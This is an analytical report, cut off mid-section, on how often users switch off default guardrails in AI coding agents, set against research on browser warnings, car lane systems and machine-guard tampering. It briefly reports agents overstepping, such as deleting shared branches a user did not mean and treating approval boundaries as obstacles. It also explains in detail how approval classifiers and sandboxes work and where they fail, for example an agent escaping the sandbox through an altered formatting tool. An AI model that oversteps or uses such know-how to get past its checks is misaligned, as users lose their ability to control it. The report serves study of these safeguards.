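# Do users switch off default AI safety guardrails for performance?

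## Which guardrails are on by default, and who can switch them off

AI guardrails are mechanisms that block, check or limit what an AI system says or does. For example, a chatbot may refuse to give instructions for making a weapon, and a programming tool may wait for the user's approval before deleting a file. A guardrail is default-on if it is active until someone changes a setting. This may be the developer, who makes the model or product; the deployer, who builds on a model or sets up a product for others; or the user, who works with the model or product.

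Much of the argument about switching guardrails off concerns agents, which are AI systems that use tools to run commands, edit files or send messages. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work directly on a programmer's files, and a mistake such as deleting a database may be impossible to undo. These agents therefore have protections that a chatbot, whose bad answers a user can ignore, has little use for. The user can often remove these protections.

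### Five kinds of guardrail

Permission prompts are the simplest kind of guardrail. The agent asks the user before taking an action and waits for an answer. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent can read files without asking but must ask before most actions that edit a file, run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or reach the network. The prompt does not check the action itself, so any protection depends on the user who reads it.

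A sandbox, by contrast, works without anyone's attention. It is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach, and in Codex the operating system enforces it. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, any program that Codex starts, such as a test runner or package manager, inherits the same limits. In the default mode, "workspace-write", Codex can edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there without asking, but it must request approval to write elsewhere or use the network. A "read-only" mode is stricter, and "danger-full-access" removes the file and network limits.

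The default is a compromise, and OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges some of its weaknesses. Codex can read most of the disk because compilers and build tools depend on files outside the project, so passwords and keys in configuration files may be readable. With the network off, a command cannot upload those keys directly, but it also cannot download a missing software library. An agent could also cause harm outside the sandbox by altering a code-formatting tool installed inside the project, in a folder that version control usually ignores. The user's editor would then run the altered tool outside the sandbox the next time the user saved a file.

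An approval classifier is a second model that reviews each proposed action and allows or blocks it, in place of the user. The next part of this section describes Claude Code's "auto mode", the example with the fullest public description.

Content filters screen text or images instead of actions. Slack, the workplace chat service, filters both what people type into its AI features and what those features return. By default, the filters target prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity. Slack may alter or block a request or reply that fails one of its safety checks. If an employee asks Slackbot, the built-in assistant, to name the least productive colleague, it replies that it can't answer.

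Developers train a model to decline certain requests, so these refusals are part of the model itself. Slack describes its own filters as an addition to the safety measures inside the language models it uses. OpenAI also treats training as a layer alongside the Codex sandbox. The sandbox limits what a command can reach, and training is supposed to make the model use that access as the user intended. Users can't switch off this training in a settings menu. To avoid a refusal, a user has to reword the request or choose another model, though someone who has a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can retrain it.

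### How an approval classifier works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post of March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and take a step towards the user's goal that the user would not have approved. It may make an honest mistake, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. It may follow instructions that someone has hidden in material it reads, which is called prompt injection. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. Anthropic tuned the classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that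 matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Most actions never reach the classifier. File reads and searches pass automatically because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later through version control, also pass automatically, as do actions that match a narrow rule the user has already set. The classifier handles everything else: shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, file operations outside the project, and the launch of subagents (helper agents that take on part of the main agent's task).

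For each of these, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's bare tool commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that "the user already approved this". It also withholds the tools' output, because an attacker would plant instructions in web pages and files. Suppose the agent reads a file that tells it to send the project's passwords to some address, and tries to do so. The classifier receives the command but not the file, and none of the user's messages ask for the passwords to be sent.

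If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it, because it doesn't see the agent's prose or the tool results. When Anthropic added both, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. With only the tool calls, the classifier let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

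The classifier's instructions are a fixed template with three slots that customers can edit: which systems to trust, what to block, and which exceptions to allow. The template tells the classifier to judge an action by its real effect, so a dangerous command inside a harmless-looking script still counts as dangerous. The classifier must also treat anything the agent chose on its own initiative as unauthorised until the user approves it, and treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order.

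The classifier decides in one or two passes. In the first, it answers yes or no in a single token, without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it clears the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model gets the same input again, this time with a final instruction to reason carefully before answering. The first pass therefore flags many actions using little compute, and the second releases most of those flagged by mistake, along with a few that should have stayed blocked.

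After a block, the session continues. The agent receives the refusal in place of the command's result, with an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the user decides how to proceed. In the March design, a run with no user present ended at that point.

A separate probe also scans incoming files and web pages for text that looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, and attaches a warning before the agent reads them. When the main agent delegates work to a subagent, the classifier reviews the task when it is assigned and the result when it is returned, because inside the subagent every instruction looks like a request from the user.

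Anthropic's later documentation describes several changes. The classifier now runs by default on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6, and it also sees CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that users write for the agent. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent now usually gets a stock phrase instead of a reason. In the March post, repeated blocks ended an unattended run. Now the agent skips the blocked action and continues with the rest, so anyone who relied on the automatic stop as a safeguard no longer has it.

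OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a narrower counterpart for Codex, a reviewer agent that steps in only when Codex asks to cross the sandbox boundary. The sandbox's limits stay the same, and actions inside them are not reviewed. OpenAI argues that the reviewer should be separate from the main agent, which is under pressure to finish its task and may come to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer looks for attempts to send data out, search for passwords, weaken security or destroy things. If the reviewer fails or times out, the action does not run.

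### Four degrees of removal

People who say they "turned off the guardrails" can mean different things, so figures on how often it happens are hard to compare without knowing which meaning applies.

The mildest way around the prompt is to leave it on and approve requests without reading them. This changes no settings, so a record of settings would still show full protection. Anthropic attributes this behavior to approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention as prompts repeat, and gives it as a reason for building auto mode.

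A user can also narrow the guardrail with allow-rules, which are standing settings that let certain actions run without a prompt. In Claude Code, `Bash(npm test)` lets the agent run only a project's tests, while `Bash(python:*)` lets it run any Python program, and so do nearly anything the user can. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats such broad rules as essentially equivalent to permission for any shell command, so Claude Code suspends them while auto mode is on and restores them when the user leaves it. Codex has similar rules, which can also add prompts. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) shows a configuration that allows one read-only command without a prompt and requires a prompt before every `git push`, which sends code to a shared server.

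Replacing a guardrail means putting another safeguard in its place. In Auto mode and Auto-review, a model, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. A programmer who runs an agent inside a disposable container (a sealed-off environment that holds only what the task needs) has swapped approval prompts for a limit on the damage the agent can do. Such replacements should not be counted as disabling without evidence of whether they leave the user better or worse protected.

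A user can also turn the guardrail off and put nothing in its place. In a coding agent this is bypass mode, in which the agent acts without permission prompts or automatic checks, except any the product keeps. Only this is disabling in the strict sense. Someone with a blanket allow-rule has technically only narrowed the prompt, but for shell commands the prompt protects them about as little as it would in bypass mode. The strict definition is still worth keeping, because someone who sets a broad rule may not know how much protection it removes, while someone who enters bypass mode interactively has to accept a warning first.

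### Who holds the switch

In Claude Code the user holds it, and the choice is finer than on or off. The product has six permission modes.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | File reads | Stays on |
| `acceptEdits` | Reads, file edits and common file commands in the project folder | Narrowed |
| `plan` | Reads, and commands that the classifier approves where auto mode is available | Replaced for commands; edits wait until the user approves a plan |
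| `auto` | Whatever the classifier lets through | Replaced |
| `dontAsk` | Only what the user approved in advance | The agent gets a refusal where it would have asked |
| `bypassPermissions` | Everything, with a few exceptions | Off |

In a terminal, users can switch between Claude Code's everyday modes with a keystroke, and the prompt for a shell command can also offer a switch to auto mode. Bypass mode takes more effort because the user has to enable it at launch, with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag or an equivalent setting. The first interactive session then opens with a dialog in which the user accepts responsibility for what the agent does unchecked. Claude Code saves the answer and does not show the dialog again. Settings stored in a project's folder cannot start bypass mode, so a downloaded project cannot switch off the prompts without the user's knowledge.

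Even in bypass mode, Claude Code applies rules that forbid an action or require a prompt. It also asks before deleting a critical location, such as the user's home folder, although users can now turn off that prompt. Administrators can block bypass mode or auto mode for a whole organisation.

Manual mode was the built-in default until August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default on most individual and team plans. From version 2.1.283, auto mode is the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions generally. Users who kept the defaults in the spring therefore had different guardrails from those who kept them at the end of the year.

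Codex has separate settings for approval prompts and the sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The flag `--ask-for-approval never` turns off the prompts but keeps the sandbox. The flag `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short, turns off both, as does selecting "Full access" from the menu below the text box in the Codex app. A Codex user who sees no prompts may therefore still be sandboxed, whereas Claude Code's command sandbox is a separate feature that is off until the user turns it on. Auto-review in Codex is also opt-in, so by default requests to cross the sandbox boundary go to the user.

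Other coding agents have similar switches. *What is YOLO Mode?*, by Jia and Sekaran of Docker, a company that sells sandboxes for agents, lists `--yolo` for Google's Gemini CLI, `--allow-all` for GitHub's Copilot CLI, and an auto-run setting for the code editor Cursor. It also lists `--full-auto` as Codex's version, but OpenAI's documentation of June 2026 described that flag as a preset that kept the sandbox on and had Codex ask before going outside it, and Vaughan reported in August that OpenAI had removed the flag. A survey question about "YOLO mode" could easily group together people with quite different amounts of protection.

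A guardrail such as a sandbox can also lapse without anyone switching it off. GitLab, which hosts code and runs agents on it, applies a sandbox only if the machine meets certain technical conditions. If the machine fails any of them, the agent runs without the sandbox and a warning is logged. Group owners and administrators can now require such runs to fail instead, though GitLab acknowledges that this cannot guarantee isolation for projects with their own software images. GitHub's Copilot app has a local sandbox, which was still in public preview in September 2026. According to ilsoftware.it's *GitHub Copilot aggiunge una sandbox locale*, a command fails by default if the computer cannot enforce the sandbox. The user can still switch the sandbox off for a session, and Copilot may offer to run a blocked operation outside it, unless an administrator has forbidden that.

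Some users cannot switch the default guardrails off. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that fell under a permission policy, and they found no way to turn this off or to approve actions in advance. They could not set a permission policy at all in ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. In their view, commercial products tend toward one of two extremes, either prompting users often or relying on automatic reviewers that users can't inspect or steer much.

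Outside coding, individual users usually have less control over the guardrails. In Slack, only workspace owners and administrators can change the content filters, which can be set to Maximum, Default or None. Maximum adds a block on profiling individual employees. The None setting removes only these filters and leaves Slack's other protections on, including its screening of links for phishing. The reasons Slack gives for lowering the setting include that the filters can block legitimate work, such as questions about company policy or searches for security information.

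Stability AI, which makes image generators, keeps its safeguards on unless a customer applies to have them turned off. The applicant has to describe its own content moderation, supply evidence that it works, and sign an agreement accepting responsibility for the images. Stability AI then decides whether to approve the application. In the terms used above, this is replacement by contract, because the deployer promises to use its own filter in place of the developer's.

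Customer.io, a marketing service that uses Google's Gemini models to write and translate messages, leaves its content filters off by default. Its *Add guardrails to the content AI creates* describes four filters that account administrators can turn on, covering harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. A count of customers who switch filters off would therefore be near zero, and it wouldn't show how many work with a filter on.

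### What "performance" covers

Users who say a guardrail hurts performance may mean any of several problems. For coding agents, the most obvious is interruption. Jia and Sekaran describe dozens of prompts for a single feature, each of which pulls the programmer away from other work. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, adds that a user who has to approve every step cannot start a large task and walk away.

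A classifier can reduce interruptions but add waiting time, because each check sends part of the session to another model and the command can't run until that model replies. At launch, Anthropic expected the effect on delay and expense to be small. Since August 2026, it has not charged Claude Code users on its individual and team plans for the classifier's work, but according to its documentation, those calls still counted towards usage for enterprise and API customers. OpenAI warns that Auto-review can also add to a customer's usage.

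Guardrails also block harmless work, such as when a sandbox stops a routine download or a filter stops an employee's question about company policy. The task then fails or needs a second attempt, and the user may not know which guardrail was responsible. Benchmark scores, the share of standard test tasks that a system completes, can reflect part of this loss because a blocked step or a needless refusal may count as a failure. They do not measure users' irritation at repeated requests for approval.

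## What research on warnings, alarms and machine guards predicts

People switch off safeguards in web browsers, cars and factories. Research on this offers a theory of why they do it, and some base rates to compare with the figures on AI.

### Why rejecting protection can be rational

Herley, a Microsoft researcher, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users who ignore security advice are mostly making a sensible choice, rather than being lazy or ignorant, as was usually assumed. Following the advice takes every user time every day, but benefits only the few who would otherwise have fallen victim. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. Spread over all users, that is about one second per person per day. A precaution that takes each user longer than that uses up more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

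His main case was phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into handing over a password. Using earlier estimates, he assumed that 0.37% of users fall victim each year and, again, that each victim loses 10 hours. That averages 2.2 minutes per user per year. Spending a minute a day checking web addresses for fakes would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long. The stolen money hardly changed the result. American banks generally refunded it, and federal rules limited liability to $50 for customers who reported the loss within two days, so checking addresses mainly protected the bank.

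Herley did not observe anyone making this calculation. His figures are consistent with users rationally choosing to ignore the advice, but users could also have ignored it out of habit. He also acknowledged that the data on victims were limited. He thought most of the advice had some benefit, but usually less than the effort it required.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, named trust, mental workload and risk among the reasons people turn automation on or off, and warned that large individual differences make the choice hard to predict. They called overreliance on automation "misuse", because people who rely on a system too much stop monitoring it. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe the opposite failure, "disuse", as under-use. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. When the navigation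 system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

A programmer using a coding agent can disuse the guardrail and overrely on the agent at the same time. Entering bypass mode does both, since the programmer gives up the guardrail and relies more heavily on the agent it was there to check. A programmer who keeps the guardrail but approves every prompt unread is also overrelying on the agent.

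### The calculation for one user

Herley's test is that advice does more good than harm only if ΔCost < Δp · H, where Δp is the reduction in the chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm a victim suffers. For an AI guardrail it helps to split both terms on the right. A user gains by keeping the guardrail only if

C < p × q × L × s

where C is the cost of keeping it for some period, such as a year, p is the chance that the agent would attempt a harmful action in that period, q is the share of such actions that the guardrail catches, L is the size of the loss, and s is the share of the loss that falls on the user. The product p × q corresponds to Herley's Δp, and L × s is the part of the harm that matters to the person making the choice.

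In an example with invented numbers, a programmer answers 50 permission prompts a day and spends 6 seconds on each, which comes to 5 minutes a day, or 20 hours over 240 working days. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the agent would try to do something serious, such as wiping a live database, and that the repair would take 1,000 hours. If the programmer would catch half of such attempts by reading the prompts, the prompts save 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50 hours of repair a year on average and take 20 hours to answer. A programmer who would have to do the whole repair alone is therefore better off keeping them.

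Now suppose the employer, colleagues and customers would bear three-quarters of the loss. The prompts still save 50 hours a year, but the programmer gets only 12.5 of those and still spends 20 hours on the prompts. The programmer is now better off switching them off, although everyone together would be better off leaving them on. In this example, the programmer's choice changes when s, the programmer's share of the loss, falls below 0.4. An employer, who bears more of the loss, has a reason to take the choice away, for instance by blocking bypass mode for the whole organisation.

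In the formula, p must be the chance of a harmful attempt, including attempts the guardrail stops, so a long run without accidents does not show that p is small. If the programmer starts approving each prompt in one second, C drops to 3.3 hours a year, but q may also drop to almost nothing. If the product also offers an approval classifier, q becomes the extra share of harmful actions that the prompts catch compared with the classifier. When that share is small, even a modest C is hard to justify.

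Users are also unlikely to know p, and experience is a poor way to learn it. With the numbers above, about one prompt in 120,000 would concern a harmful action. At that rate, nine in ten programmers would answer a year's 12,000 prompts without seeing a harmful action.

### False alarms and repetition

The largest body of data on how people respond to security warnings comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how often users dismissed each type of warning and went on to the page. It covered 25,405,944 warnings, mostly from May and June 2013, using data that Mozilla Firefox and Google Chrome collect from consenting users. Felt worked at Google, which makes Chrome, and Akhawe had been an intern at Mozilla.

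| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error (the browser can't confirm the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users therefore heeded five of the six warnings, which is evidence against the view that users ignore all warnings. Earlier laboratory studies had found much higher click-through rates, often between 55% and 100% for certificate errors. Better-designed warnings explain some of the gap, but the laboratory setting probably contributed too. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues asked participants why they had clicked through, 46% said they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The same problem affects laboratory experiments on permission prompts.

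The certificate warnings stand out, and they also had the most false alarms. The list behind the malware and phishing warnings was very rarely wrong. A certificate error usually meant that someone had set up a harmless site badly, and Herley knew of no case in which such a warning had saved anyone. Users may have learned from this which warnings to ignore. But the warnings also differed in appearance and in the danger they described, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of false alarms.

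A narrower comparison supports the same reading. Chrome's certificate warnings differed between errors only in one paragraph of explanation. The most common error, an unknown issuer, made up 56% of the warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of them. Expired certificates made up 17.6%, and users clicked through 57.4%. Users had clicked through about half of the unknown-issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt regard this as consistent with warning fatigue, the browser counterpart of approval fatigue. However, they could not follow most individuals over time, so they did not observe anyone's attention declining. The difference may instead reflect users' surprise at an expired certificate on a site that had worked before.

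Extra clicks did not seem to deter people much. Chrome users dismissed malware warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though it took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. About 85% of Firefox users who opened the last dialog for a certificate error confirmed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that users decide once and then click through the remaining dialogs. If so, the warning dialog before bypass mode will stop few of the people who have already typed the command for it.

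Firefox also remembered a user's decision about a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits a second one nine times. The same behaviour gives a clickthrough rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Approval rates for coding agents have this problem too, because an allow-rule stops the prompts that the user would have approved, so those approvals aren't counted.

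Users with more technical skill may override warnings more often, which matters because the users of coding agents are mostly programmers. Linux users dismissed 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no protection against phishing. People running Chrome's experimental nightly version dismissed 54.8% of its malware warnings, more than twice the usual rate. But Linux users were the least likely to dismiss Chrome's malware warning, and Akhawe and Felt only assumed that Linux and nightly users were more skilled.

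### Annoyance and design

Driver aids in cars are closer to a guardrail with an off switch than browser warnings are, since dismissing a browser warning leaves it in place for next time. Lane departure systems, which warn a driver who drifts out of lane or steer the car back, have been unpopular. *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, describes an early check of Hondas that owners had brought in for service. Lane departure warning was on in only a third of the cars, while forward collision warning was on in all but one. IIHS's explanation was that many drivers found the lane systems annoying.

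The figures have since improved greatly. In a 2018 study summarised by Wakeman (2025), 51% of the cars had their lane system on, with a range of 21% to 77% between manufacturers. The newest figures come from *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2025), which examined more than 2,000 cars from six manufacturers at dealerships around Washington, DC, and found the lane systems on in 87%, with a range of 56% to 99%. Use of front crash prevention averaged 93% in both studies, so drivers did not just become keener on safety equipment in general.

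Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade magazine, reported that manufacturers had largely solved the annoyance problem. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) credits both manufacturers and growing awareness among drivers. Design seems to matter in the newer study. Systems that could steer the car back were on more often than those that only gave a warning, and visual speed warnings were on in 70% of cars but audible ones in only 14%. The researchers recorded whether a system was on, not who had last changed it, so factory settings may explain part of that gap. Both studies covered only cars brought to a dealership, and the owners of those cars may not be typical.

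Lane systems with an off button were off more often than those that drivers had to turn off through a settings menu. This seems to conflict with the browser evidence on extra clicks. The difference may be that a browser user wants a particular page at that moment and will click until it opens, while a driver mildly irritated by a beep may not bother to look for the setting. A programmer whose agent stops every minute is probably more like the browser user.

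Factory workers also bypass safety devices. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study of German metalworking firms for the country's accident insurers, found that workers mostly defeated physical barriers such as safety doors. They seldom defeated light curtains, which stop the machine when someone reaches through a beam and do not block the view of the work. In a later survey, *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, published in 2024 by the insurers' umbrella body, DGUV, 45.4% of respondents thought that workers often or constantly defeated movable barriers, and 14.9% thought the same of devices such as light curtains.

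Some guards made the job impossible. The full 2006 report, available from DGUV, examined machines on which workers had defeated a guard for setting up or for automatic running. For about 30% to 40% of these machines, there was no safe way to do the work with the guard in place. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) therefore argues that designers should remove the reason for tampering by building in a safe way to set up, adjust and repair the machine. A programmer is in much the same position when a sandbox blocks a download the task depends on. C is then the loss of the whole task, which hardly any plausible risk will outweigh.

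### How dangerous it seems to the person doing it

The German study's best-known figure, that workers had defeated about 37% of machine guards temporarily or permanently, is an average of estimates. The researchers asked 940 people, about two-thirds of them safety inspectors or safety specialists, what share of guards they believed workers had defeated. The companies' own safety specialists put the share at just under a third. Later publications, including KANBrief and DGUV's follow-up, present the 37% figure as something the study had demonstrated.

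The follow-up, an online survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022, put the share at 27.2% of machines. The difference from the earlier 37% does not show a decline, because that figure was for guards and this one is for machines, across many more industries. Respondents also chose to take part. Still, two surveys of people who know the workplaces well put the share between a quarter and two-fifths for equipment that protects workers from moving blades or presses.

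In 2004, inspectors, usually with the operators' help, documented 202 cases of tampering with machine guards. Defeating a guard took 12 minutes on average, and in about three-quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy anything. In nine out of ten cases, the tampering would have been quick to undo. Yet when workers had defeated a guard for one particular kind of work, they left it defeated during automatic running in 69% of cases. Someone who enters bypass mode for a single awkward task may well stay in it afterwards.

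On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors rated the risk from the tampering at 4.23 on average, while operators rated it at 2.53. The report treats the inspectors' rating as roughly right and attributes the operators' lower rating to experience, since people who repeatedly see nothing go wrong conclude that nothing ever will. Herley would have been more inclined to believe the operators, because he thought users often understand the actual risks better than the experts who warn them. The accident data can't show which group was right. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near misses on these machines, but some may have had nothing to do with the tampering, and the researchers had no comparable set of machines with working guards.

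Whoever is right, these workers were risking their own hands, so their share of the loss, s, was about as large as it can be. Many still removed the guard. A high s evidently does little to stop someone who believes that p is close to zero.

Firms tolerated the tampering in almost 60% of the 202 cases, and operators were explicitly expected to do it in about 14%. In the follow-up survey, respondents whose managers had tolerated at least one case estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% among other respondents. They were also twice as likely to report an accident due to tampering (36.8% against 17.9%). The same people answered all these questions, so those with a low opinion of their firm could have overstated tolerance, tampering and accidents alike. In the original 2004 survey, respondents most often gave time as the reason for tampering, with 43% of answers citing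 saving time, being short of time or producing more.

### Predictions for AI, and where the comparison fails

If AI users behave like drivers and machine operators, they will mostly leave alone a guardrail that seldom interrupts them. Users can largely stick with a default even when changing it takes one click. When Firefox users overrode a certificate error, the box that made the exception permanent was already ticked, and they unticked it only 21.3% of the time. AI users will probably turn off permission prompts before other protections, because the prompts interrupt constantly and nearly always over something harmless. More users are likely to turn prompts off as they become more frequent, and a redesign that cuts the interruptions should keep more people protected without having to persuade them.

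The size of these effects is much harder to predict. In Akhawe and Felt's data, Chrome browsers that showed any certificate warnings averaged fewer than four in about five weeks. Jia and Sekaran describe dozens of permission prompts for a single software feature. A browser also warns because it has detected something suspicious, whereas permission prompts appear for whole categories of action, dangerous or not. Both differences suggest that people will tire of prompts faster than of browser warnings.

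Removing the guardrail can also change the risk. A driver who turns off lane warnings still drives the same roads, but a programmer who turns off permission prompts can leave the agent running for hours, or run several at once, so the agent takes many more actions and has more chances to do harm. Being able to walk away may also be worth far more to the programmer than the 20 hours a year in the example. Past experience of p is a weaker guide than it is in a factory, because a press behaves much the same from year to year while developers replace their models every few months. Attackers can also change how they hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

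A machine operator usually had to work either with the guard or without it, but users of coding agents can often replace the prompts with a classifier or a container. Data from cars and factories don't show how many would choose a replacement over no safeguard.

The formula may not apply to content filters and trained refusals, because it assumes that the user would regard the harmful action as a loss. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a fraud regards that help as a benefit, and the victims are other people. Better design will not persuade that user to keep the filter on, which is a reason for the developer to control the setting.

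## Usage records: how often guardrails are switched off

Most published figures on how people set the guardrails of a working AI product concern Claude Code and come from Anthropic, which sells it. Anthropic can record which mode a session starts in and how a user answers each prompt, so its figures don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit, though the company chose what to count. It published several of the most striking figures in an August 2026 post explaining why auto mode was replacing permission prompts as the default.

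### Auto-approval rises with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracked interactive Claude Code use by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic didn't introduce auto mode until March, so no approval classifier was checking these actions. Users could have reached full auto-approval through bypass mode or through allow-rules so broad that no prompt appeared, and the figure may mix the two.

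Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as a steady build-up of trust, but adds that some users may have been setting the product up to suit themselves, since it asked for approval by default at the time. Selection could also explain part of the rise. Someone who signed up after 19 September would have had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by mid-February. People who use a coding agent that heavily may have preferred auto-approval from the start, so the curve may partly reflect differences between heavy and light users.

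Over the same range of experience, interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users (a turn is the agent's work after one message from the user). The two trends are compatible because users who approve each action in advance can refuse a bad one at the prompt and seldom need to interrupt, whereas interrupting is the main way to stop an agent that no longer asks. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them, though it notes that they may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The Decoder, a technology news site, considered the increase small, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

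Monitoring is also a weaker protection than a prompt that someone reads, because an interruption comes after the agent has started work and can't restore a deleted database. People also don't seem to interrupt mainly for safety. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being "slow, hanging, or excessive" (17%). Only "excessive" comes close to overreach, and Anthropic did not count it separately.

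Independent data show a lower interruption rate. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had installed a tool that logs their work with coding agents. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the final code the agent wrote, and the rate stayed stable over the months of the study. Users objected in words far more often, after roughly 46% of prompts, and did so about as often when the agent had written nearly all the code, so they were paying attention to the results. Baumann and colleagues warn that people who opt in to public logging are early adopters. The rate was also tracked over calendar time, which doesn't show whether individuals interrupt more with practice.

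### A quarter of sessions start in bypass mode

Anthropic's August post gives the fullest set of figures. They cover a range of behavior, from approving without reading to switching guardrails off.

| Share | What Anthropic counted | What happened to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Permission prompts that users approved | Left on, read or unread |
| 49.5% | Active command-line users who had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands | Narrowed, in many cases almost to nothing |
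| 62% | Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Anything from slightly narrowed to off |
| 25% | Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | Off, though possibly with a container in its place |

These shares can't be added or subtracted, because one is a share of prompts, one of sessions and two of users. None of them measures how often a classifier replaces the guardrails.

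The 25% figure comes closest to measuring disabling in the strict sense. It is about double the figure in the most recent American study, in which researchers found the lane system off in 13% of cars. It is also close to the average estimate in the German survey, whose respondents thought someone had tampered with a guard on 27% of machines. Because the German figure is based on estimates, the similarity may be a coincidence.

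Because Anthropic counted sessions, someone who opens five a day in bypass mode has the same effect on the figure as five people who open one each. The February study suggests that heavy users approve actions automatically more often, so the share of people who usually work in bypass mode is probably below 25%. The 25% also leaves out sessions that start with prompts and switch to bypass mode later, which makes the count of sessions too low. Users can switch this way if they launched the session with a flag that allows it, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions` as one such flag.

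The data also exclude runs without a user present. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity. Bypass mode could well be more common in these runs because nobody is there to answer permission prompts, but Anthropic has not published a figure.

The most serious gap is that Anthropic does not report how many bypass sessions ran inside a container or another sandbox. Some users deliberately combine bypass mode with a sandbox. Docker's sandbox, for instance, starts the Cursor agent in "YOLO mode", without approval prompts, by default. Such a session counts as replacing the guardrail. If half of Claude Code's bypass sessions were sandboxed, only one interactive session in eight would have had its guardrail removed without a replacement. If hardly any were, the figure would stay near one in four.

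In Anthropic's data from October 2025 to April 2026, a typical session had about four turns, and each user message led to around 10 actions on average. Bypass mode might therefore let through roughly 40 actions in a typical session, though many would be file reads, which need no approval in any mode.

The two studies measured different things, so the difference between February's 40% and the later 25% does not show that users became more cautious. The 40% describes only the most experienced users and may include people who relied on allow-rules. By the summer, users who disliked prompts could also choose auto mode, which would have drawn some of them away from bypass mode. Even if the measures were comparable, an average of 25% across all sessions would fit a population spread between the 20% of new users and the 40% of experienced ones.

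The 62% is the least informative of the four figures. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a user clicks "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves the choice permanently, but only for that command in that project folder. The 62% therefore counts someone who once stopped the prompts for running tests in one project, or who tried bypass mode once and went back, the same as someone who works in bypass mode every day. It is still an upper limit on the share of users who had ever used bypass mode.

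These records all describe users of one product, many of them programmers. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people and could infer an occupation in about 70% of the sessions. Computing jobs were the largest group. More technical browser users dismissed warnings at higher rates, and if that pattern holds here, people in other occupations might bypass guardrails less. But they might also be less able to judge a shell command, and so have less reason to keep a prompt that relies on their judgment.

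### Allow-rules broad enough to permit almost anything

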